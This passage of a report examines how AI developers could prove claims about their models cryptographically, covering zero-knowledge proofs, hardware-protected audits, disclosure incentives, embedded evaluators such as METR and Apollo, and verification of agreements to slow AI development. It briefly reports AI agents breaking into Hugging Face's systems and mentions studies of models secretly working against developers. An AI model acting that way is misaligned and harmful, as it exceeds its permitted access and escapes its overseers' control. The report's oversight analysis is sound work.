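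T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000 proofs

A developer that published 300 proofs a week would reveal its model in about 63 weeks. *Sable* is meant for open-weight models, where this does no harm.

A developer can hide secret weights by adding random terms before coding the list. If it adds a random multiple of x² to the line, one opening reveals nothing about the weights, but three openings still determine them. Adding more random terms makes more openings safe, but only a finite number.

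FlashProve's commitment has a limit of this kind. *Sable* gives the limit as 688,127 batches at most. With 24 requests per batch, that is the roughly 16 million requests mentioned earlier. One H100 would need almost five years to prove that many requests of 1,024 tokens, but a thousand H100s would need less than two days. A new commitment takes 39 minutes, so the limit is manageable even for a large service.

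It does require careful bookkeeping. The developer has to count proofs across all its machines. The new commitment also won't match the value in the evaluator's report, so the developer must show that both contain the same weights. Each proof also needs fresh random numbers to disguise its contents. If a server restored old numbers from a backup and reused them, an attacker could subtract one proof from another to cancel them out. For example, 40 + r and 55 + r look random separately, but their difference reveals that the hidden values are 15 apart.

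Song's design would remove the limit by checking the opened places inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees their contents. The design needs a one-time setup proof, which took about an hour for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

### Seven true answers

A verifier who chooses the questions can learn a secret from proofs that leak nothing individually. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations to train a model. She may ask whether the total exceeded any threshold she likes, and the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof of each answer. The true total is 3.4 × 10²⁶. She always picks the middle of the remaining range:

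| Threshold (× 10²⁶) | Was the total higher? | Remaining range (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | No | 1.00 to 5.50 |
| 3.25 | Yes | 3.25 to 5.50 |
| 4.38 | No | 3.25 to 4.38 |
| 3.81 | No | 3.25 to 3.81 |
| 3.53 | No | 3.25 to 3.53 |
| 3.39 | Yes | 3.39 to 3.53 |
| 3.46 | No | 3.39 to 3.46 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n answers the range is 9 × 10²⁶ / 2ⁿ operations wide. After seven answers, she knows the total to within about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 per cent of its value. Three more would narrow the range to less than 10²⁴.

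She learns much less if the thresholds are fixed in advance. A total above one threshold is also above every lower one, so seven fixed thresholds can only place it in one of eight bands, compared with 128 when she adapts each question to the last answer. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, each band is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ wide, 16 times as wide as before. With a single threshold set by law, the proof reveals one fact, and the law may already make that fact public. Under SB 53, for example, a company that publishes the framework required of large developers has in effect disclosed that it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

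The list of statements has to be the same for all verifiers, because otherwise they could ask different questions and pool the answers. It should also fix the dates on which the developer proves them. A regulator who asked every week whether a training run had passed 10²⁶ operations would learn roughly when it did, and from that how fast the developer was training. Where several rules apply, the developer can prove in a single statement that it meets all of them. If it fails one, this reveals less than separate proofs would, because verifiers can't tell which rule it failed.

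Fixed statements make it harder to investigate something unexpected. A compromise would be to allow the regulator a few follow-up questions. Three yes-or-no answers can sort the possibilities into at most eight groups, so both sides would know the limit on what she could learn.

### Audits in which both sides keep secrets

A developer that proves its model's test score has to run the model on the questions, so it sees them. To hide the questions as well as the model, the developer and the auditor need a way to compute on both without showing them to each other. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, presented approaches to auditing a model without the developer sharing the model or the auditor sharing her test.

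One way to do this is with protected hardware. In outline, such an audit could have five steps:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only a score. Both inspect its code.
2. A server loads the program into a protected area, and its chip signs an attestation.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, encrypted so that only this program can read them.
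4. The program runs the model on the questions and marks the answers. It signs a result that contains the score and commitments to the model and the test.
5. The program erases the weights and the questions.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this type for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The system is also meant to let users verify later that they are talking to a model that complied. A prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1, which showed that the approach is feasible. But Llama-3.1's weights are public, so the prototype did not have to protect a frontier developer's secrets from a determined opponent.

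*Cove*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, points out that existing systems use a custom protocol for each kind of audit and have to establish trust again whenever the arrangement changes. It proposes workflows that organisations could combine for audits with several parties, each holding private weights, code or tests. This would be useful if, for example, a government institute wrote the questions, a private company ran the audit and a cloud provider owned the machines.

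Keeping the questions hidden from the developer also lets the evaluator reuse them instead of paying experts to write new ones.

The agreed output limits what each side can learn. A score between 0 and 500 carries less than nine bits of information, so even a hundred audits would reveal almost nothing about the weights as a whole. Audits could still reveal specific facts about the model, however. An auditor who submitted a test with a single question would learn whether the model could answer it, so the program should require a minimum number of questions. The program must also resist more direct attacks, such as a test file designed to make it print the weights.

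If the auditor sees only a score, she also loses the chance to read a strange answer and ask a follow-up question, which is often how people discover unexpected problems. The two sides could agree to release a few answers, though this would reduce secrecy. They also have to agree on where to keep the machine, because someone could physically tamper with it. For a classified test or a frontier model, they would probably need a site run by someone both sides trust.

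### Trade secrets, redactions and lawsuits

Trade-secret law in the United States and the European Union protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company usually keeps this protection when it shows a trade secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but loses it when it publishes the secret. A zero-knowledge proof should leave the protection of the weights intact, but it does not protect the facts in the statement being proved. For example, a company that publicly proves how much computation it used can no longer call that figure a secret.

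*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes a conflict between companies that want to protect trade secrets and auditors who need access to their data and models. The redactions that SB 53 permits are a compromise between the two, and developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. With proofs, the public could learn more despite the redactions. If a developer removed a test score from its report, it could prove that the score was below the limit in its own framework without revealing how far below.

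Developers may worry more about lawsuits. A proof stored as a file can last for years, and anyone can check it. Suppose someone follows dangerous advice from a chatbot and sues. If she kept the answer with a valid proof of every token, the developer could hardly deny that its committed model gives that answer. The evaluator's report, which carries the same commitment, might also show what the company knew about the model's dangers. It is uncertain how courts would treat such evidence, but a cautious lawyer could advise against creating it.

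The additional risk for an honest developer is smaller than it may seem. Courts can already order companies to hand over internal records, and a commitment mainly makes it harder to alter those records before handing them over. A proof can also help the developer's defence, because the harmful answer would fail the check if someone had forged it or a reseller had swapped the model.

A developer can also avoid leaving a lasting proof. In the map protocol from the beginning, the verifier could have written the whole record of the conversation herself, without the prover, so the record convinces nobody who wasn't there. A developer could use such a live exchange to convince a regulator, who would then have no proof to pass on to a court or a newspaper. But the regulator also couldn't use the proof to enforce the law, and the public would again have to take somebody's word for the result.

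### Is secrecy a barrier or a pretext?

Developers have good reasons to refuse outsiders a copy of their weights, and no method yet protects all their other secrets. FlashProve reveals the architecture and may leak information through timing. Nobody has yet shown that audits in protected hardware can handle the largest models. Snyk's account of the reasoning blocks shows that a secret can escape from a service even if nobody breaks the encryption, so developers have reason to be wary of any new system that handles their weights.

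Proofs about training data are less advanced. The work that Policharla describes could show, without revealing the data, that a dataset had certain statistical properties, that a model was trained on it and that the same model answered every query. But it did so for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a 4 GB dataset and an overhead of about 4,000 times. Newer schemes such as *zkLLMPoT* are designed for language models. Until they work at the scale of frontier training, a developer can fairly say it has no practical way to prove these facts without disclosing secrets.

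A sceptic could reply that developers also decline to do things that would reveal almost nothing. Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's tools for evaluating models did not sign their results when Ansari reviewed them, although a signature discloses nothing beyond the result itself. Whether secrecy is a good excuse therefore depends on the request:

| Request to the developer | What it would reveal | Is secrecy a good reason to refuse? |
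|---|---|---|
| Publish a commitment to each released model, with added randomness | How many versions exist and when they appeared | Rarely |
| Sign the result of a test that it already reports | Nothing new | No |
| Commit to the complete text of a redacted report | Nothing about the redacted passages | No |
| Prove that sampled answers came from the committed weights | The architecture, with FlashProve, and possibly more through timing | Partly |
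| Prove facts about training data or computation | The answers, and much more if the verifier chooses the questions | Often, unless the statements are fixed in advance |
| Give an outside evaluator a copy of the weights | The model | Yes |

A developer might still refuse the easier requests for other reasons, such as legal risk or a lack of interest from customers, but it should then have to defend those reasons. If a developer says that a request would expose trade secrets, a regulator could ask it to name the secret and explain how the exact statement to be proved would reveal it.

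## Why would a developer adopt it, and what holds it back?

Even a developer that could protect all its secrets would need a reason to pay for proofs. It might want protection from intruders, reassurance for customers, cheaper audits, credibility with regulators or evidence about its rivals' behaviour. A developer that adopts proofs before its rivals do would gain only some of these benefits.

### What would a company gain by going first?

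The clearest benefit to a developer is protection against intruders and disloyal employees. A company wants to know if someone secretly alters its model, whatever its competitors are doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore argues that developers have their own incentive to adopt inference verification. It also describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. By contrast, a company that slowed its AI development alone would fall behind.

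Anthropic's prototype supports this argument, since Anthropic set the goal itself. But a company gets this benefit by checking its own systems, without showing anyone the results. That gives it a reason to build tools such as signed token traffic, but not to open them to outsiders.

Customers who fear being given a different model from the one they chose could reward a company more directly. A hospital that has tested a model on its own cases wants to keep using that model, and it might pay extra for proof that it is. Proofs would also protect a developer's reputation when other companies resell its model, since customers could tell if a reseller had substituted a cheaper one. There is little evidence of demand so far. None of the four large services that Ansari reviewed offered such proofs, which suggests that big customers have not insisted on them.

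A proof of model identity could spare an evaluator from repeating her tests, but it saves the developer money only if evaluators and regulators accept it. Proofs could also give a developer credibility with regulators, but neither SB 53 nor the EU code promises lighter supervision to a company that proves its claims cryptographically. A developer would gain assurance about its rivals only if they produced proofs too.

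A good reputation can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect, though less often, with customers and the media.

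Amodei benefits if people believe this account, and he gives no figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the practice but notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Cryptographic proof is also harder to explain to a job candidate than a promise to let independent experts into the building.

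### When is silence bad news?

Economists have a standard model of when companies voluntarily reveal their quality. In separate papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can prove their quality for free and cannot fake a proof. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If nobody proves anything, buyers expect 50. Sellers above 50 can earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then realise that the remaining sellers are all below 50 and offer them only 25, so those between 25 and 50 prove their quality too. This continues until almost every seller except the very worst has disclosed, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

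Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. Verrecchia's version resembles an AI developer's situation because the cost comes from giving useful information to competitors.

Let c be the cost of a proof, in the same units as quality, and suppose that sellers below some threshold t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so buyers pay them t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

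t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 10, sellers below 20 stay silent. Those above 60 disclose first, because they can earn more than 50 even after paying for the proof. Those above 40 follow, then those above 30, 25 and 22.5, but the cutoff never falls below 20. A seller of quality 15 would keep only 5 after paying for the proof, but would earn 10 by staying silent. If c is above 50, even a perfect seller would keep less than the 50 that silence earns, so everyone stays silent.

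Jovanovic pointed out that sellers in this model may spend more on disclosure than is good for society, because a proof mostly moves money from one seller to another. This matters less for safety claims, where a proof could also prevent harm by exposing an untested AI model.

Ronald Dye (1985) added another reason for silence. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can hide among those with no news. The same reasoning applies if customers don't know whether a developer is able to prove anything. Suppose a share p of developers can produce proofs, regardless of their quality, and customers know this share but not which developers it includes. If proofs are free, the developers that can prove their quality but choose not to are those below

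t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The table gives this threshold for several values of p, and the corresponding threshold when a proof costs 10.

| Share of developers able to prove | Able developers stay silent below (free proof) | Able developers stay silent below (cost of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 59 |
| 50% | 41 | 52 |
| 90% | 24 | 35 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

When only a tenth of developers can produce proofs, a cost of 10 deters developers of above-average quality from offering one. Customers hardly think less of a developer that offers no proof, because they assume it probably lacks the technology.

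### Does the model fit AI?

The market for frontier models currently resembles the first row of the table. None of the large services offers proofs, so customers have little reason to be suspicious of a developer that doesn't. FlashProve's public code could weaken this excuse, but a rival can still reasonably reply that a research prototype built for a converted open-weight model and limited to 1,024 tokens would not work for its own service.

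A developer that proves only a random sample of its answers spends little on computing. If c is large for a frontier developer, most of it must come from engineering, legal risk, or the loss of secrets or freedom of action.

A proof also covers only part of what customers care about. Suppose a developer's quality has two unrelated parts, such as how closely the service matches the tested model, worth 0 to 20 points, and how well the safeguards work, worth 0 to 80. If a proof can establish only the first, the calculation above applies only to that part. The threshold is still 2c, so a cost of 10 deters every developer from offering a proof, instead of only the bottom fifth.

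The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good quality. If a developer proves that its filter blocks 98 per cent of questions about dangerous viruses, a regulator may be pleased, but a vaccine researcher may expect the filter to refuse her questions too, so the developer might prefer to prove nothing. Buyers also have to notice that a developer has offered no proof before they can punish it, and most people who use a chatbot have never heard of these proofs.

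### Verifiable claims and costly signals

Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable claims that people can assess with evidence and arguments. They argued that published principles were not enough because outsiders could not tell whether a developer was following them. They recommended institutional, software and hardware measures, including outside audits, payments to people who find safety problems, secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power. Brundage has since concentrated on outside audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he, Dreksler and colleagues argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading companies.

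Economists also study costly signals, which can be informative even when they prove nothing directly. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which a degree can identify able workers even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that less able workers would find it too difficult to obtain. The political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for governments to make a signal believable. They can spend money they can't recover, or tie their own hands by creating a penalty for backing down later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed how such signals could work for AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

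A developer sends a signal of the first kind when it spends heavily on a proof system, and one of the second kind when it publishes a precise rule and then proves that it follows the rule. The spending is weak evidence of good character, because building the system costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. The content of the proof is stronger evidence, because a company serving the wrong model cannot produce it at any affordable price. This evidence would be just as strong if compliant companies could produce proofs for almost nothing, whereas an ordinary costly signal loses its value when anyone can afford it.

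### Costs beyond computing

Proofs could slow down engineers. A developer may change its weights, filters and hidden prompts often, and a service that proved all of them would need new commitments each time. An engineer fixing an urgent fault in a filter would also have to update the proof system, or let proofs fail until someone did.

Anthropic's roadmap gives some evidence of how a company weighs such drawbacks. In its mock-up of a highly secure company, most of the effort went into building test environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. After early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. These restrictions were much more severe than a proof system would need, but the example shows that a technically possible safety measure can still go unadopted because it slows people down.

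A permanent record of failures is another deterrent. A company that checks its service more often will find more errors, including harmless ones that it then has to explain. One that checks nothing has no errors to report and, in Dye's model, can remain among those excused for having no evidence. Developers also face a real legal risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

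### Anthropic gives up a pledge

Developers also value the freedom to change their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, with version 3.0. The new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. It also relied less on fixed safety levels, each with required protections, and more on "strong" arguments that the risks are under control.

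Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The new policy distinguishes between what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises the stricter course only when it is in the lead. If competitors have strong safety measures, it plans at least to match them. The policy doesn't clearly address the case that seems most likely to him, a strong competitor with weaker protections.

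Mowshowitz argues that the old safety levels were useful because they required Anthropic to do what it had promised, even when this became expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the company decides whether its own argument is strong enough, and he concludes that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". He also says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

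Flexibility lets a developer drop checks that don't seem useful. Anthropic reports that it checked a sample of its training data and rewards against the published principles for its Claude models. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. If it had promised to prove every month that it had run the check, it would have had to keep running an apparently useless procedure or explain publicly why it had stopped. The company says its roadmap is "subject to change", but also that it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them.

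Cryptographic proofs would not have preserved Anthropic's pledge to pause. Whether safeguards are "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and a company can change its policy regardless of what it has proved in the past. Proofs could only have shown which policy was in force on a given day and, if the policy was precise enough, whether the company had followed it. The proofs would have added little in this case because Anthropic announced the change openly.

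The episode is better evidence about incentives. Anthropic was unwilling to keep a burdensome promise that its rivals had not made, but seven months later it volunteered to let outsiders examine its work closely. Both decisions make sense if a company objects less to scrutiny than to losing control of its future choices. If so, a developer would be more willing to prove which model it is serving than to bind itself to stop training at a fixed threshold, because the proof leaves it free to change models tomorrow. However, this is only one company, and scrutiny can also restrict its choices if bad publicity forces it to act.

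### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies endorsed a different way to make their promises checkable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his view that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised the same kind of access.

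Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, which it wouldn't have to do with a zero-knowledge proof.

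The first team consists of six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may criticise these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

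METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to the article, the company may still share details when the need is great enough. FlashProve would be worse in this one respect for a developer with the same worry, because its proofs reveal the architecture to everyone who checks them.

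Fears about trade secrets nearly led to much tighter terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

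OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but that Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm.

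Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and approves in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it does not fulfil the pledge. Altman's quick response fits Amodei's race to the top, but the pilot shows that a company can adopt a practice in name more easily than in substance. The same could happen with cryptographic proofs if, for instance, a developer advertised "proven answers" when each proof covers only one token.

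The table compares embedded evaluators with a proof of model identity.

| | Proof of model identity | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | To anyone who checks, the architecture with FlashProve, and possibly more through timing | To evaluators, internal systems and records; to the public, a report with possible redactions |
| What it costs | With FlashProve, 72 to 94 times the computing used for prompt processing, for each answer checked, plus engineering | Skilled staff, secure workplaces and employees' time |
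| What it can judge | Whether the committed weights give the stated answer | Whether tests, safeguards and procedures are good enough |
| What the public must trust | The mathematics and the checking software | The evaluators, and the access the company gives them |

Expert staff could be expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That is far more than it would cost to prove a few hundred answers a week, but it also pays for much broader work.

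Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on people and procedures, including whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. A proof that a released model has the right weights would not reveal any of this.

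The work also requires judgement about evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether Anthropic provided enough information to support its claims in part of a February 2026 risk report. The report relied on unpublished material, including an internal survey of how staff used the company's models. A human reviewer can ask whether such a survey supports the conclusion, but readers of the review can't check the survey themselves.

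Human evaluators have limited time. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their capacity just keeping up. He still prefers them to having no evaluators.

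Cryptography could help evaluators use their time better. If the developer made cryptographic commitments to its records as it created them, evaluators could choose a random sample instead of relying on documents the developer selected. This would fit the approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

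### What would companies prove without being asked?

Companies are most likely to prove claims that are easy to check, reflect well on the company and matter to someone who can reward it. Privacy claims already meet these conditions, which helps explain why Apple and Meta adopted attestation for personal data before any frontier developer offered public proofs of safety compliance. Proof of model identity is a plausible next step, perhaps as a paid option for banks, hospitals and other customers that depend on a particular version.

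Companies might also sign or prove good test results, but they could report only the tests on which their models did well. If an average model takes 20 unrelated tests, its best result will be around the 95th percentile on average, because the expected maximum of 20 random draws between 0 and 1 is 20/21. A valid proof of that result would make an ordinary model look excellent. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the test in advance or requiring companies to report every result.

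A developer would have much less reason to prove that its incident log is complete, that it has stayed under a computing limit, or that it will pause when a model becomes dangerously capable. Such proofs could expose failures, help competitors or restrict its future choices. Even a developer with an excellent record might not offer them, because customers don't yet expect them and rivals could continue without them.

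## Could rival developers prove to each other that they are holding back?

A proof of model identity concerns one answer, which both sides can see. A promise of restraint, such as "we will not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations this year", is much harder to prove. The developer would have to account for training, which occupies thousands of chips for months, and show that no run anywhere exceeded the limit. A valid proof of every detail of one training run would not rule out a larger run in another building.

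*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research institute RAND, divides the problem into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared run could take place in a hidden data centre, or in a known one whose owner has not accounted for all its chips' time. Cryptography helps most with checking declared uses, while finding undeclared ones depends largely on counting chips, inspecting buildings and talking to people.

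### The demand for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to develop better ones. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to start one immediately.

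Their difficulty is that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pressure to slow down grew in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common framework for slowing down.

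Fist, Khan and colleagues call "pacing" a vague term and propose a narrower meaning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They suggest that government and industry set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP thinks the United States could enforce such limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action. A reliable international agreement would currently need large-scale inspections or data centre closures, so without better verification technology "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

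IFP therefore recommends a consortium led by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would fund research, build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify, and provide hardware for experiments. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use small clusters, with prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology, so the contest could reveal weaknesses that the technology's inventors have missed.

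### How reliable do the checks have to be?

A simple example with two firms shows what verification has to achieve. If both hold back, each receives a payoff of 3. A firm that cheats undetected receives 5. If the checks expose cheating or raise a false alarm, the agreement collapses, both firms race, and each receives 1.

Let d be the probability that the checks expose a firm that cheats, and f the probability of a false alarm when both comply. A firm that expects its rival to comply can compare its two options:

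Complying pays 3(1 − f) + f = 3 − 2f

Cheating pays 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d

Complying is at least as good if 3 − 2f ≥ 5 − 4d, which means

d ≥ 0.5 + f/2

If there are no false alarms, checks that catch half of all cheating are enough to deter it. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, they have to catch 60 per cent. Both detection rates are far below the near-certainty that cryptographers expect of a proof, because a firm can be deterred even if it has a fair chance of getting away with cheating. But the checks do not deter cheating if they accuse too many honest firms. If they catch 60 per cent of cheating but have a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, a firm's payoff is 2.6 from cheating and 2.4 from complying.

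The result depends on the stakes. If a secret lead could decide the whole race, the payoff from undetected cheating might be 21 instead of 5, and the checks would have to detect at least 90 per cent of cheating even if they never raised a false alarm.

The example also assumes that each firm expects the other to comply. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a richer model in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back to protect their own profits when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their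 newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A check that reveals a violation within a week is therefore more useful than one that takes six months.

But faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot restart after stopping and are unsure whether their rival is rational. With moderate trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop early. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early becomes attractive again. With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that verification would work best alongside other ways of building trust. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar lesson from the paper in *Import AI 468* (2026). He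 thinks a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, and would also require tools to verify that information.

### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Early zero-knowledge proofs of training covered simple models, such as the logistic regression mentioned earlier, or small parts of the process. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) surveys this work and describes a system called VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model and is much cheaper than training a new one. The paper also cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a full training run would multiply the run's cost by about 500,000.

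Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by proving only random samples of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its dataset, the initial weights and a precise description of the training procedure.
2. At each training step, the developer's chips hash some of the intermediate values, and the developer publishes the hashes. A device that the auditor trusts also hashes the data passing between servers, so the developer cannot invent records of a run that never happened.
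3. The auditor chooses a step and some of its values at random. The developer reruns that part from saved weights and proves that the results follow the declared procedure and match the hashes.

For a large matrix product, the auditor would check 4,605 random entries. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Each proof would also include a running total of operations and show that it was below a limit set in advance, so the auditor could check compliance during the run without learning the model's design. Unlike FlashProve, this scheme would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed.

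The researchers estimate that a developer with a $100 million budget for training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to spend an extra $2–10 million. Most of this cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same results every time. They have measured that part on a model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100s. Hashing the intermediate values added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent with their current method, and they hope to reduce this to between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

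These figures exclude making the proofs. The researchers estimate that checking one complete training step involves about 26 trillion small equations. They estimate that a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors can prove about a billion of these a second, so proving one step would take about seven hours. They still expect proofs to cost less than 1 per cent of the training budget, because the auditor would select few steps and usually check only parts of them.

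The complete system exists only as a design, and its target performance is "not yet measured". Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates changes to the weights, for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The researchers consider this the riskiest of 13 open problems, because failing to solve it would force them to redesign the protocol. Their estimate of 36 months to a deployable proof of concept also depends on coordinated progress on the other problems.

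The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and runs spread over several data centres, all of which are increasingly common at the frontier. Even when the design does cover a run of this size, random hardware faults could cause 100 to 1,000 errors in it, and a cheating developer might disguise deliberate changes as faults. Most importantly, the auditor can check only the runs it knows about.

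### Proofs about training data

Rivals might agree to avoid certain training data instead of limiting computation. IFP's example is data from gain-of-function virology, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

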